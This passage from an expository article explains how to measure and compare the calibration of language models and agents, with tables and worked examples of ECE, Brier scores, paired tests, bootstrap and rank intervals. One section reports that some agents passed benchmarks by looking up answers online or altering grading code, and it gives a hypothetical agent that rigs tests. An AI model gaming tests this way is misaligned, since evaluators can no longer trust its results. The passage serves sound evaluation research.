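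The highest ECE at any single step can't reliably be used to detect the problem. It was 2.3 times the pooled ECE, but it was typically 2.2 times the pooled ECE even in simulations of a perfectly calibrated agent, because late steps have few runs. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap and the number of runs at each step.

They repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same questions, and with two open models on ALFWorld, where agents had up to 50 steps:

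| Model and task | Success rate | Checkpoint ECE | Early signed gap | Late signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were more overconfident late in their runs than early. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B but had about twice the checkpoint ECE. Gemini's late overconfidence was measured at only 13 checkpoints, so its size is very uncertain.

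On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about individual steps throughout the run, but late in the run they were heavily overconfident about the run as a whole. An evaluator who logged only one of these two confidence values couldn't infer the calibration of the other.

### A baseline that knows only the step number

Confidence can look informative just because it changes as a run goes on. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the agent's confidence with a baseline that estimates the chance of success from the step number alone. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, the baseline had a lower checkpoint ECE than the agent's own estimates (0.046 against 0.125) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.562 against 0.591). Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

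The other experiments gave mixed results. Gemini's estimates ranked its HotpotQA runs significantly better than the step number did. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs clearly better than the models' estimates did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B's estimates and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama's. Llama's AUROC is so far below chance that ignoring its estimates would have been better than using them.

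The baseline should use only what a user could know during the run. Adding the total number of steps raised its AUROC on HotpotQA to 0.645, but a user at step 2 can't know that total, and it partly reveals whether the run succeeded. Runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, while runs that reached the step limit succeeded 13% of the time.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates three reasons why confidence might be higher in successful runs: the task is easy, the run is near its end, or the agent can tell that this attempt is going well. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step, isolates the third reason. This comparison requires several runs per task, and tasks that the agent always solves or always fails contribute nothing to it.

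Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to improve its stated confidence in three simulated environments, which raised its AUROC on recorded runs to between 0.68 and 0.85. A baseline using only the step number and output length did better in two of the three environments. In live tests, the trained agent's stated confidence indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was less useful for distinguishing good attempts from bad ones.

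Some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from how Hathidara handled missing values, counting any step without a readable confidence as 50%. In one comparison, the untrained model gave a readable confidence only 8% of the time, so most of its values were identical and its AUROC was bound to be near 0.5.

Other measures of confidence don't reliably predict an agent's success either. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 on two kinds of simulated customer service. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.69, and measures based on token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement between repeated runs, using five models and four sets of tasks. Agreement between runs was often the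 best predictor of success, but no method worked well everywhere. Measuring agreement also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to run the whole task several times, and it is impractical if the agent sends real emails or deletes real files.

### Counting runs, not checkpoints

Checkpoints from one run share one outcome, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs with 50 checkpoints each and succeeds in half of them. Treating the 1,000 checkpoints as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for its success rate. The correct standard error is 11 points, because there are only 20 independent outcomes.

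An evaluator who resamples the log to estimate uncertainty should therefore draw whole trajectories, keeping each one's checkpoints together. If the agent attempted each task several times, the evaluator should draw whole tasks, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty. Lin and colleagues did this on ALFWorld. In their HotpotQA experiment, resampling trajectories instead of checkpoints widened the interval only slightly, from ±0.027 to ±0.032, because the runs averaged just 3.2 steps. Hathidara resampled individual steps for the recorded runs and acknowledges that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

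Long runs also get more weight in the score, because they have more checkpoints. Giving every HotpotQA run equal weight raised the checkpoint ECE from 0.125 to 0.147. A comparison of agents that take different numbers of steps should include both scores, because the first describes a typical checkpoint and the second a typical run.

### Agents that stop when unsure

Some agents stop or ask for help when their confidence falls below a threshold. This may be exactly what users want, but it removes outcomes from the log. In this invented example, an agent reaches a checkpoint in 100 runs:

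| Stated chance of success | Runs | Would succeed if continued | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | 16 (40%) | −20 points |

The agent is underconfident about the second group. If it stops those 40 runs and the evaluator drops them, the agent looks perfectly calibrated. If the evaluator counts them as failures, the agent looks overconfident by 20 points in that group, because it stated 20% confidence and none of the runs succeeded. Both treatments hide that the agent gives up too easily.

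To measure calibration, the evaluator can turn off the stopping rule, let every run continue to the end, and record where the agent would have stopped. The evaluator can run a second test with the rule on to see whether stopping saves money or prevents harm. If continuing would be dangerous or too expensive, the evaluator can continue a random sample of the stopped runs in a sandbox and give them extra weight to represent the rest.

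### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' estimates of success at three stages of 100 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each task. A second agent, using the same model but not allowed to change files or run the tests, estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. Before the attempt it saw only the task and the code, during the attempt it also saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished fix.

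| Model | Success rate | Estimate 25% of the way through | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on when in the run it gives its estimate. Claude was underconfident by 10 points three-quarters of the way through and overconfident by 34 points when it reviewed the finished fix. A comparison of GPT and Claude is therefore meaningful only if both estimates come from the same stage.

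The drop in confidence during the runs was also uninformative, since it was similar in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, the AUROC was 0.53 for GPT, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude.

This pattern differs from the one on HotpotQA, where overconfidence grew with each step, partly because the studies chose checkpoints differently. Kaddour and colleagues placed them at fractions of each run's total length, so every run contributes to every column and the success rate is the same in each. Lin and colleagues used the step number, so only unfinished runs contribute to the later steps. The step number is more useful for live monitoring because nobody knows a run's total length until it ends.

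Kaddour and colleagues suggest that estimates made beforehand distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished fix, perhaps because a plausible fix is reassuring. All three models showed this pattern, but the evidence is weak. For GPT, the AUROC was 0.62 (interval 0.50–0.75) for estimates made beforehand and 0.58 (interval 0.46–0.70) for reviews.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this prompt lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad fixes, so it made the reviewer less confident without making it better at spotting failures. Ordinary recalibration reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01.

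The three agents also differ in accuracy, which affects their signed gaps. After the attempts, the gaps were 38 points for GPT, 34 for Claude and 55 for Gemini. The 4-point difference between GPT and Claude is too small to mean much with 100 tasks. Claude succeeded less often than GPT, but its estimates were also lower, so its gap was no larger.

### Agents that judge their own forecasts

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, studied agents that do a whole piece of research and then judge the result. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. It built a forecasting model, stated the probability that the model would beat a simple historical average, and reached a conclusion. Liu then scored the model on the next 360 months. These are the results for the cases in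 which the agent concluded that its model would win:

| Agent | Mean stated probability | Share that won | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% | +18 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% | +21 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% | +31 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% | +46 points |

All four agents were overconfident, but the table doesn't rank their calibration fairly because their accuracy varies from 8% to 48% and each agent judged a forecasting model it had built itself. The agents also reached positive conclusions on different series. In 110 of the 350 series, none of the candidates could predict returns, yet the agents announced a winning model in 16% to 44% of those.

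The table also leaves out low estimates. The three commercial agents announced a winning model if and only if they put its chances at 50% or more. If their estimates were noisy, selecting only the high ones would make the agents look overconfident even if their estimates were right on average. A fairer comparison would cover every series and every stated probability, including those below 50%.

The probabilities added almost no information to the agents' yes-or-no conclusions. Using them improved the Brier score of predictions about which models would win by at most 0.005, and the improvement could have been zero.

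The conclusions also depended heavily on the instructions. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Terra announced a winning model for 34% of the series when a sentence in the prompt described this kind of forecasting as very unlikely to work, and for 87% when the sentence instead stated that earlier research had found a real signal. Even with identical instructions and data, two runs of the same commercial agent reached opposite conclusions 12% to 20% of the time. An evaluator who runs each agent once per task can't tell how much of a difference between agents comes from this variation.

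### Errors in the outcome column

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, or fail despite doing it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need to read records of what agents did, because a pass or fail doesn't show how the agent got that result. In the paper's examples, some agents passed by looking up the answers online, finding the fix in a project's later history, or changing the grading code. Others failed because a tool was missing, the instructions conflicted, or the grader was too strict.

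Both kinds of error can reverse a calibration ranking. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks and state 80% confidence every time. Twenty of the tasks are broken, so proper solutions to them fail. Agent A solves 80 tasks properly, including 16 broken ones, so it is recorded as passing 64. Agent B solves 60 properly, including 12 broken ones, and passes another 32 by changing the tests, so it is recorded as passing 80. Agent B therefore appears better calibrated, although Agent A's stated confidence matches its rate of proper solutions and Agent B's is 20 percentage points too high.

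| | Stated confidence | Passed | Apparent gap | Properly solved | Gap for proper solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 64 | +16 points | 80 | 0 |
| Agent B | 80% | 80 | 0 | 60 | +20 points |

B looks perfectly calibrated because the tests it passes through shortcuts offset its overconfidence about solving the task. But if B was asked whether its work would pass the tests, its stated confidence of 80% was accurate. The evaluator should therefore specify whether confidence refers to passing the tests or solving the task, and log both outcomes when they differ.

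Faulty tasks can be common in agent benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer requests, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They also estimated how often 13 agents would succeed on all of five attempts at a task. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. Faulty tasks could therefore account for most of an agent's apparent overconfidence on the original benchmark.

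Faults can also affect only some agents, which is worse for a comparison. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* experiment, two of the three scaffolds used a different version of a program than the grader did. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version, and the grader crashed. Bulut found that the public results file for a Gemini 3 Pro run marked all 500 tasks as failures, although the run scored 69.6% on the leaderboard. Anyone who used that file to measure calibration would have concluded that Gemini was greatly overconfident.

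To find the faulty τ-bench tasks, Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They gave two language models the full record of each run and the answer key, but not the grade, and asked whether the run should have passed. They then checked each flagged task by hand. Long records are expensive to process, and the judging models make mistakes. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a specific behaviour in a record is much easier than doing the task, and they recommend testing the judge against human labels.

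A search that starts with failures will miss agents that passed by taking a shortcut. Liu found such a shortcut in an earlier set of simulated returns, which reused blocks of real data. Some agents' models used the repeated sequences to predict what came next. The same sequences appeared in the test period, so these models could beat the historical average without finding anything that would work on real investments.

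## Testing whether one model is really better calibrated

One model can beat another on any of these scores by luck, because a test contains only some of the questions an evaluator could have asked. *ConfidenceBench*, a ranking of leading models by their stated confidence, shows how much difference luck can make.

### The benchmark

For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

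- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

The questions are private to prevent contamination. Each model answered all of them three times, stating its confidence each time. A refusal or unreadable reply counted as a random answer with 25% confidence. A human volunteer also took the test once, with internet access and one minute per question.

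Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. These are some of the results, with places out of 16 because they include the human:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Place | ECE | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 2 | 0.086 | 7 |
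| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 3 | 0.053 | 1 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 4 | 0.067 | 2 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 8 | 0.078 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 16 | 0.344 | 16 |

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence and consider it safer than overconfidence. Some of the answers may have been easier to guess than intended, although the human got only 28% right. The effect on the ranking is probably small, because a model that stated 25% and was right 40% of the time would add 0.15² = 0.0225 to its Brier score on those questions, or about 0.006 over the whole test.

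The rule for refusals also matters, because a random answer at 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave an unreadable reply 18.7% of the time. Most refusals in the study were on word-lookup questions, often for copyright reasons, and some other models were badly overconfident on those questions.

The benchmark ranks calibration by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Claude Opus 4.6 only because it was more accurate. If each model had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and Claude 0.182 (lower is better). Gemini's actual score was 0.040 lower than this baseline, and Claude's was 0.079 lower. By ECE, Gemini falls to seventh place and the human comes first.

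### The luck of the questions

The published results include the standard deviation of each score across the three runs. It was 0.006 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 at standard effort, whose Brier scores were 0.103 and 0.117. If variation between runs were the only source of error, the difference of 0.014 would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.006² / 3) = 0.005, and Claude's lead would be nearly three standard errors.

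However, all three runs used the same 200 questions. Another 200 questions of the same kind might have suited GPT-5 better, and repeating the original ones can't reveal that. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise" and the variation due to the choice of questions "data noise". Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each model's answers never change when the questions are repeated. There is no prediction noise, but the number right would typically vary by about five from one set of questions to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

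Data noise doesn't matter if users care only about the exact questions in a benchmark, as with a driving test whose questions are all published. Users don't need to know the colour of that kiosk in Madrid, so *ConfidenceBench* is useful only if its results apply to other questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population. One person wrote all the questions in *ConfidenceBench*, so for that test the assumption is convenient rather than literally true. A standard error based on it describes how the scores might change with more questions of the same four kinds, but not with questions on other subjects.

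### Paired differences

If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. For the Brier score, the difference on question i is

dᵢ = (c − y)² for model A − (c − y)² for model B

with each squared error averaged over the runs. The estimated difference between the models is the mean of the dᵢ, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by the square root of the number of questions.

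Pairing the models' errors by question makes the comparison more precise because models tend to make large errors on the same questions. Suppose each model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5. The differences between paired errors then also have a standard deviation of 0.25, because √(0.25² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.25²) = 0.25. With 200 questions, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.018. If the models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, it would be 0.025.

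ffrench-Constant and colleagues report only aggregate results, so an outsider can't calculate the paired differences. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval for Claude's lead over GPT-5 is

0.014 ± 1.96 × 0.018 = −0.021 to 0.049

The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show which of the two has the better Brier score, or that they are equally good. GPT-5's score could be anywhere from 0.02 better to almost 0.05 worse.

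This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed 0.25, because the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.10 for the interval to exclude zero. As a rough check, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained one open model in five ways and compared each version with the original on 965 forecasting questions. One version improved the Brier score by 0.013, which was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.16 to 0.21 for the paired differences. Models from different developers probably differ more than two versions of the same model do.

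More runs would hardly help either. Under the same assumption, eliminating all the variation between runs would reduce the standard error only from 0.0177 to 0.0170. In paired comparisons of accuracy, however, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging several answers per question can make a test much more sensitive. An evaluator can find out which kind of noise is larger by running a small pilot with several answers per question.

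*ConfidenceBench* supports some conclusions, such as that Claude Opus 4.6 scores better than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The difference is 0.264, which would be more than seven standard errors even if the standard deviation were 0.5. The claim that more reasoning improves calibration has weaker support. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, and the gap between low and high is too small to be convincing with 200 questions.

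### How many questions are enough

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. To detect a difference of 0.014 with s = 0.25, an evaluator needs about 2,500 questions. The last column of this table applies when the pair is one of 105 and the evaluator corrects for all of them, which raises 1.96 to 3.49:

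| Difference in Brier score | Questions for one planned comparison | Questions for one of 105 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 470 |
| 0.02 | 1,200 | 2,900 |
| 0.014 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 4,900 | 11,700 |

*ConfidenceBench* is large enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 between two models chosen in advance. The bird-taxonomy benchmark had only 54 questions, too few to confirm a small difference. ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that leading models can match or exceed the human, but confirming a lead of 0.002 would take more than 120,000 questions and many more people.

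Small differences in Brier score can still matter. If a model's confidence is 10 percentage points too high on every answer, that adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its score. An error of about 12 points on every answer would add 0.014, which users might well care about even though 200 questions can't detect a difference that small.

### The bootstrap and related questions

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by drawing new sets of questions from the old one. For a test like *ConfidenceBench*, the procedure is:

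1. Draw 50 questions at random from each category, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every model's answers to a drawn question together, including repeated runs.
3. Recalculate the difference between the two models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Drawing questions within each category keeps the mix of questions the same as in the original design. Miller thinks the bootstrap is unnecessary for a plain average such as the Brier score, because the formula for the standard error gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for scores whose standard error has no simple formula.

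Both methods can give wrong results if the evaluator treats related questions as independent. If five word-lookup questions concern the same book, a model that knows the book well may get all five right. The evaluator should therefore draw whole groups of related questions, as with whole trajectories for agents. Miller found that allowing for groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions share a passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

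Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small mathematics model and school problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to another. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. A standard approximation is that grouping multiplies the variance by

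1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For the templates, ρ was about 0.74. For coding tasks from the same software project, it was only about 0.03.

Drawing whole groups works poorly when there are few of them. Qiu's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and only 53% with two software projects. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval to match gave coverage of 93% to 98%. Writing questions from many sources is better still.

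Resampling whole groups doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals written by language models. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the order of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

### Correcting for many pairs

Fifteen models make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally well calibrated, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average.

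The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of even one false claim to 5%. It divides 5% by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/105, or about 0.0005. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/105, the next with 0.05/104 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient, and limits the expected share of false claims among the differences reported. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, and applies them to every pair so that users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

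An evaluator who planned a single comparison in advance doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. Comparing the winner with the runner-up doesn't count as planned, because the results determined which models those were. The winner of a large field has usually had some luck. If nine equally good models took a test like *ConfidenceBench*, and the difference between any two models' scores on each question had a standard deviation of 0.25, the best and worst overall scores would be about 0.037 apart on average. In *ConfidenceBench*, the first and ninth models are 0.046 apart.

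### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of places. To find a model's best possible place, the evaluator counts the models that are significantly better and adds one. To find its worst possible place, the evaluator subtracts the number of models that are significantly worse from the total. These are the results for some of the *ConfidenceBench* models, assuming a standard deviation of 0.25 for every pair and using the Bonferroni correction. Two models then have to be about 0.062 apart to count as different:

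| Model | Brier score | Published place among the 15 models | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 1 | 1–9 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 3 | 1–9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 9 | 1–11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 12 | 10–14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 15 | 15 |

With the question-level results, the evaluator could calculate the standard deviation for each pair instead of assuming it. The developers could publish these results without revealing the questions by listing each model's squared error by question number.

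*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds its intervals from paired tests in a similar way, but applies Holm's correction separately to each model's comparisons. The resulting intervals can be narrower, and each has a 95% chance of being right for a model chosen beforehand. That chance isn't guaranteed for a model chosen because it leads the table. Quoting the leader's interval requires the intervals for all the models to be right at once, as with the correction for all 105 pairs.

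Bootstrapping the whole leaderboard and recording how often each model takes each rank can be unreliable when models are tied. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, this worked when no models were tied, but when some were, the intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time. Their own method covered them 98% of the time. The bootstrap has trouble with ties because its resampled gaps center on the observed gap between two models, even when the true gap is zero.

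Another problem with public leaderboards is that people check them repeatedly as results come in. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times as questions accumulated. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs. Stopping as soon as one model seems to be ahead can therefore mean reporting one of these false claims as the result.

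Their solution gives each ordered pair of models an imaginary gambler, who bets on every question that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model isn't better, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that the stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. To cover all the pairs among 15 models, the simplest version lets the evaluator declare a difference only after a stake has grown 4,200-fold. The evaluator can then check after every question and stop at any time. The method needs a fixed list of models, questions in random order, and a score between 0 and 1 for each question. One minus the squared error is such a score, so the method works for Brier scores, but it doesn't work for ECE, which has no score for individual questions.

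Khosravi and Huo also suggest reporting which models are certainly among the best three or five, and grouping models into tiers. Readers may find these summaries easier to use than a long list of overlapping ranges.

### Differences in ECE

The evaluator also can't use the paired formula for ECE, because ECE doesn't have a score for each question. The evaluator has to use the bootstrap instead and recalculate both models' ECEs in every resample.

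The bootstrap adds to ECE's upward bias in small samples. In the earlier example of a calibrated model that always states 70%, ECE averaged 3.6 percentage points with 100 answers. Resampling those answers adds about as much random variation again, which raises the average to about 5 points. An interval made from the resamples can therefore exclude zero, the model's true ECE.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, confirmed that bootstrap intervals miss the true error too often when it is small. They developed an interval for a version of ECE that averages the squared gaps, using an estimate that removes most of the bias. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while theirs was 0 to 8.3%. They tested the stated confidence of four open language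 models on 100 questions about business ethics. Three had ordinary ECEs of 7.2%, 9.0% and 13.9%, but none of these three was significantly miscalibrated.

The bias in ECE can differ between models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out, so subtracting one model's ECE from another's doesn't necessarily cancel it. For example, the earlier comparison of honest and flat reports showed that the bias tends to be smaller for a model that always states the same confidence.

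To check for this, the evaluator can simulate a perfectly calibrated version of each model, as in "Scoring the log", and compare the two average ECEs. If they differ by nearly as much as the models' real ECEs, the real difference is probably bias. The evaluator can also repeat the comparison with a bias-corrected estimate and with different bins. A lead that disappears under either isn't strong enough to report. *ConfidenceBench* reports an ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5 at standard effort and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference far too small to show which is better calibrated.

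The signed gap is easier to test because it is a plain average. The evaluator can replace the squared error for each question with confidence minus outcome and use the same paired formula.

### What to decide before looking at the data

None of these tests protects against an evaluator who tries many analyses and reports the best one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a simulated study of whether an irrelevant number sways language models' estimates. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Trying a new combination takes only seconds and costs pennies, and the unsuccessful ones do not appear in the published paper.

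The remedy is to file a plan before collecting the data. Vaccaro's template asks for exact model versions, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the rules for refusals and exclusions, and the smallest effect that matters. It also asks how many prompts the researcher tried beforehand, since a prompt chosen because it gave the desired result will tend to give it again. A plan for a rematch between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 might contain these choices:

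| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Metric | Difference in mean Brier score; signed gap and ECE as secondary results |
| Prompts | Three confidence prompts, weighted equally |
| Exclusions | None; after two retries, a refusal counts as a random answer at 25% |
| Smallest difference that matters | 0.02 |
| Questions | 1,200 new ones, with no analysis until both models have answered all of them |

We can also conclude that two models are about equally good if the whole 95% interval for the difference between them lies between −0.02 and 0.02, because any real difference is then too small to matter. With 1,200 questions, the interval would extend 0.014 either side of the estimate, so it would fit within that range only if the estimated difference was less than about 0.006 in either direction.

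Using several prompts guards against error that more questions can't reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied language models that grade text. In two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored variation between prompts and between grading models. As the sample grew, confidence intervals based on these standard errors narrowed and missed the true value more often.

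A plan can cover models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 models, filed its full protocol in March 2026, and committed to a rule for which later models would count. The confirmatory test used Grok 4.20, the first eligible release, and tests on five later models checked whether the result persisted. A calibration benchmark could use the same approach, which has the advantage that nobody can tune the prompts or scoring to suit a model that hasn't come out.

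## What a ranking of the best-calibrated systems shows

Suppose model A ranks first by ECE and model B ranks second, the log is complete, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. The ranking then supports only the claim that, on these questions and under this elicitation protocol, A's stated probabilities were closer to A's success rates than B's were to B's.

Even this claim depends on recording confidence correctly. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models for answers and confidence on 1,500 questions from MMLU. In the first version of the results, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530, barely above chance. The script had entered 50% for 980 replies in which it found no stated confidence. Without those entries, the model's AUROC was 0.800, among the highest in the study, although only 518 answers remained.

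The claim also applies only to the prompts in the test, and adding a second score doesn't extend it to other prompts. Xia and colleagues found that ECE and the Brier score were strongly related, but that neither captured robustness to rewording.

### Whether the order holds in new domains

The 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME) provide a rough check. These are the ECEs for six of the models, with places out of 12 in brackets:

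| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0% (1) | 3.3% (3) | 24.2% (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.7% (2) | 2.6% (1=) | 17.6% (3) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 58.5% (3) | 2.6% (1=) | 7.2% (2) |
| Grok-3 Mini | 60.8% (5) | 4.4% (6) | 5.9% (1) |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% (9) | 3.5% (4) | 73.8% (10) |
| Phi-4 | 84.1% (11) | 14.2% (12) | 84.7% (12) |

The calibration ranking is fairly similar across the three benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.89 between SimpleQA and AIME, 0.75 between SimpleQA and MedQA, and 0.66 between MedQA and AIME. However, a different system ranks first on each benchmark, and GPT-4o drops from fourth in medicine (MedQA) to tenth in mathematics (AIME).

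Accuracy may explain part of the ranking's stability. On AIME, the six best-calibrated models were also the six most accurate, in the same order. The 12 models also vary greatly in size and ability, and a ranking of closely matched leaders would probably be less stable.

A model's general tendency towards high or low confidence seems to carry over somewhat from one set of questions to another. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve a problem. Across five sets of these judgements, on mathematics and general knowledge, the median correlation between models' rates of saying yes in one set and their rates in another was about 0.5. But steady confidence of this kind produces the hard-easy effect wherever accuracy varies.

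The evidence on discrimination is less encouraging. In Cacioli's study, models' overall AUROC on one random half of the questions had a correlation of 0.87 with their overall AUROC on the other half. But each model's pattern of strong and weak subjects was much less consistent between the halves, with a median correlation of only 0.16. A table of each model's best subject would therefore have been mostly noise, even with 1,500 questions.

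Twenty of the models had also taken another test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROCs on the two tests had a correlation of zero. The tests differed in both the questions and the way models expressed confidence, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models have one general ability to judge their answers or separate abilities for different subjects. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), four models answered trivia questions, and the confidence of all four was least informative on science and technology. The subject mattered more for some models than for others. A user with questions in a new domain therefore needs a new comparison, although a model that does badly on several varied tests is unlikely to do well on the next one.

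### Knowledge and awareness of errors

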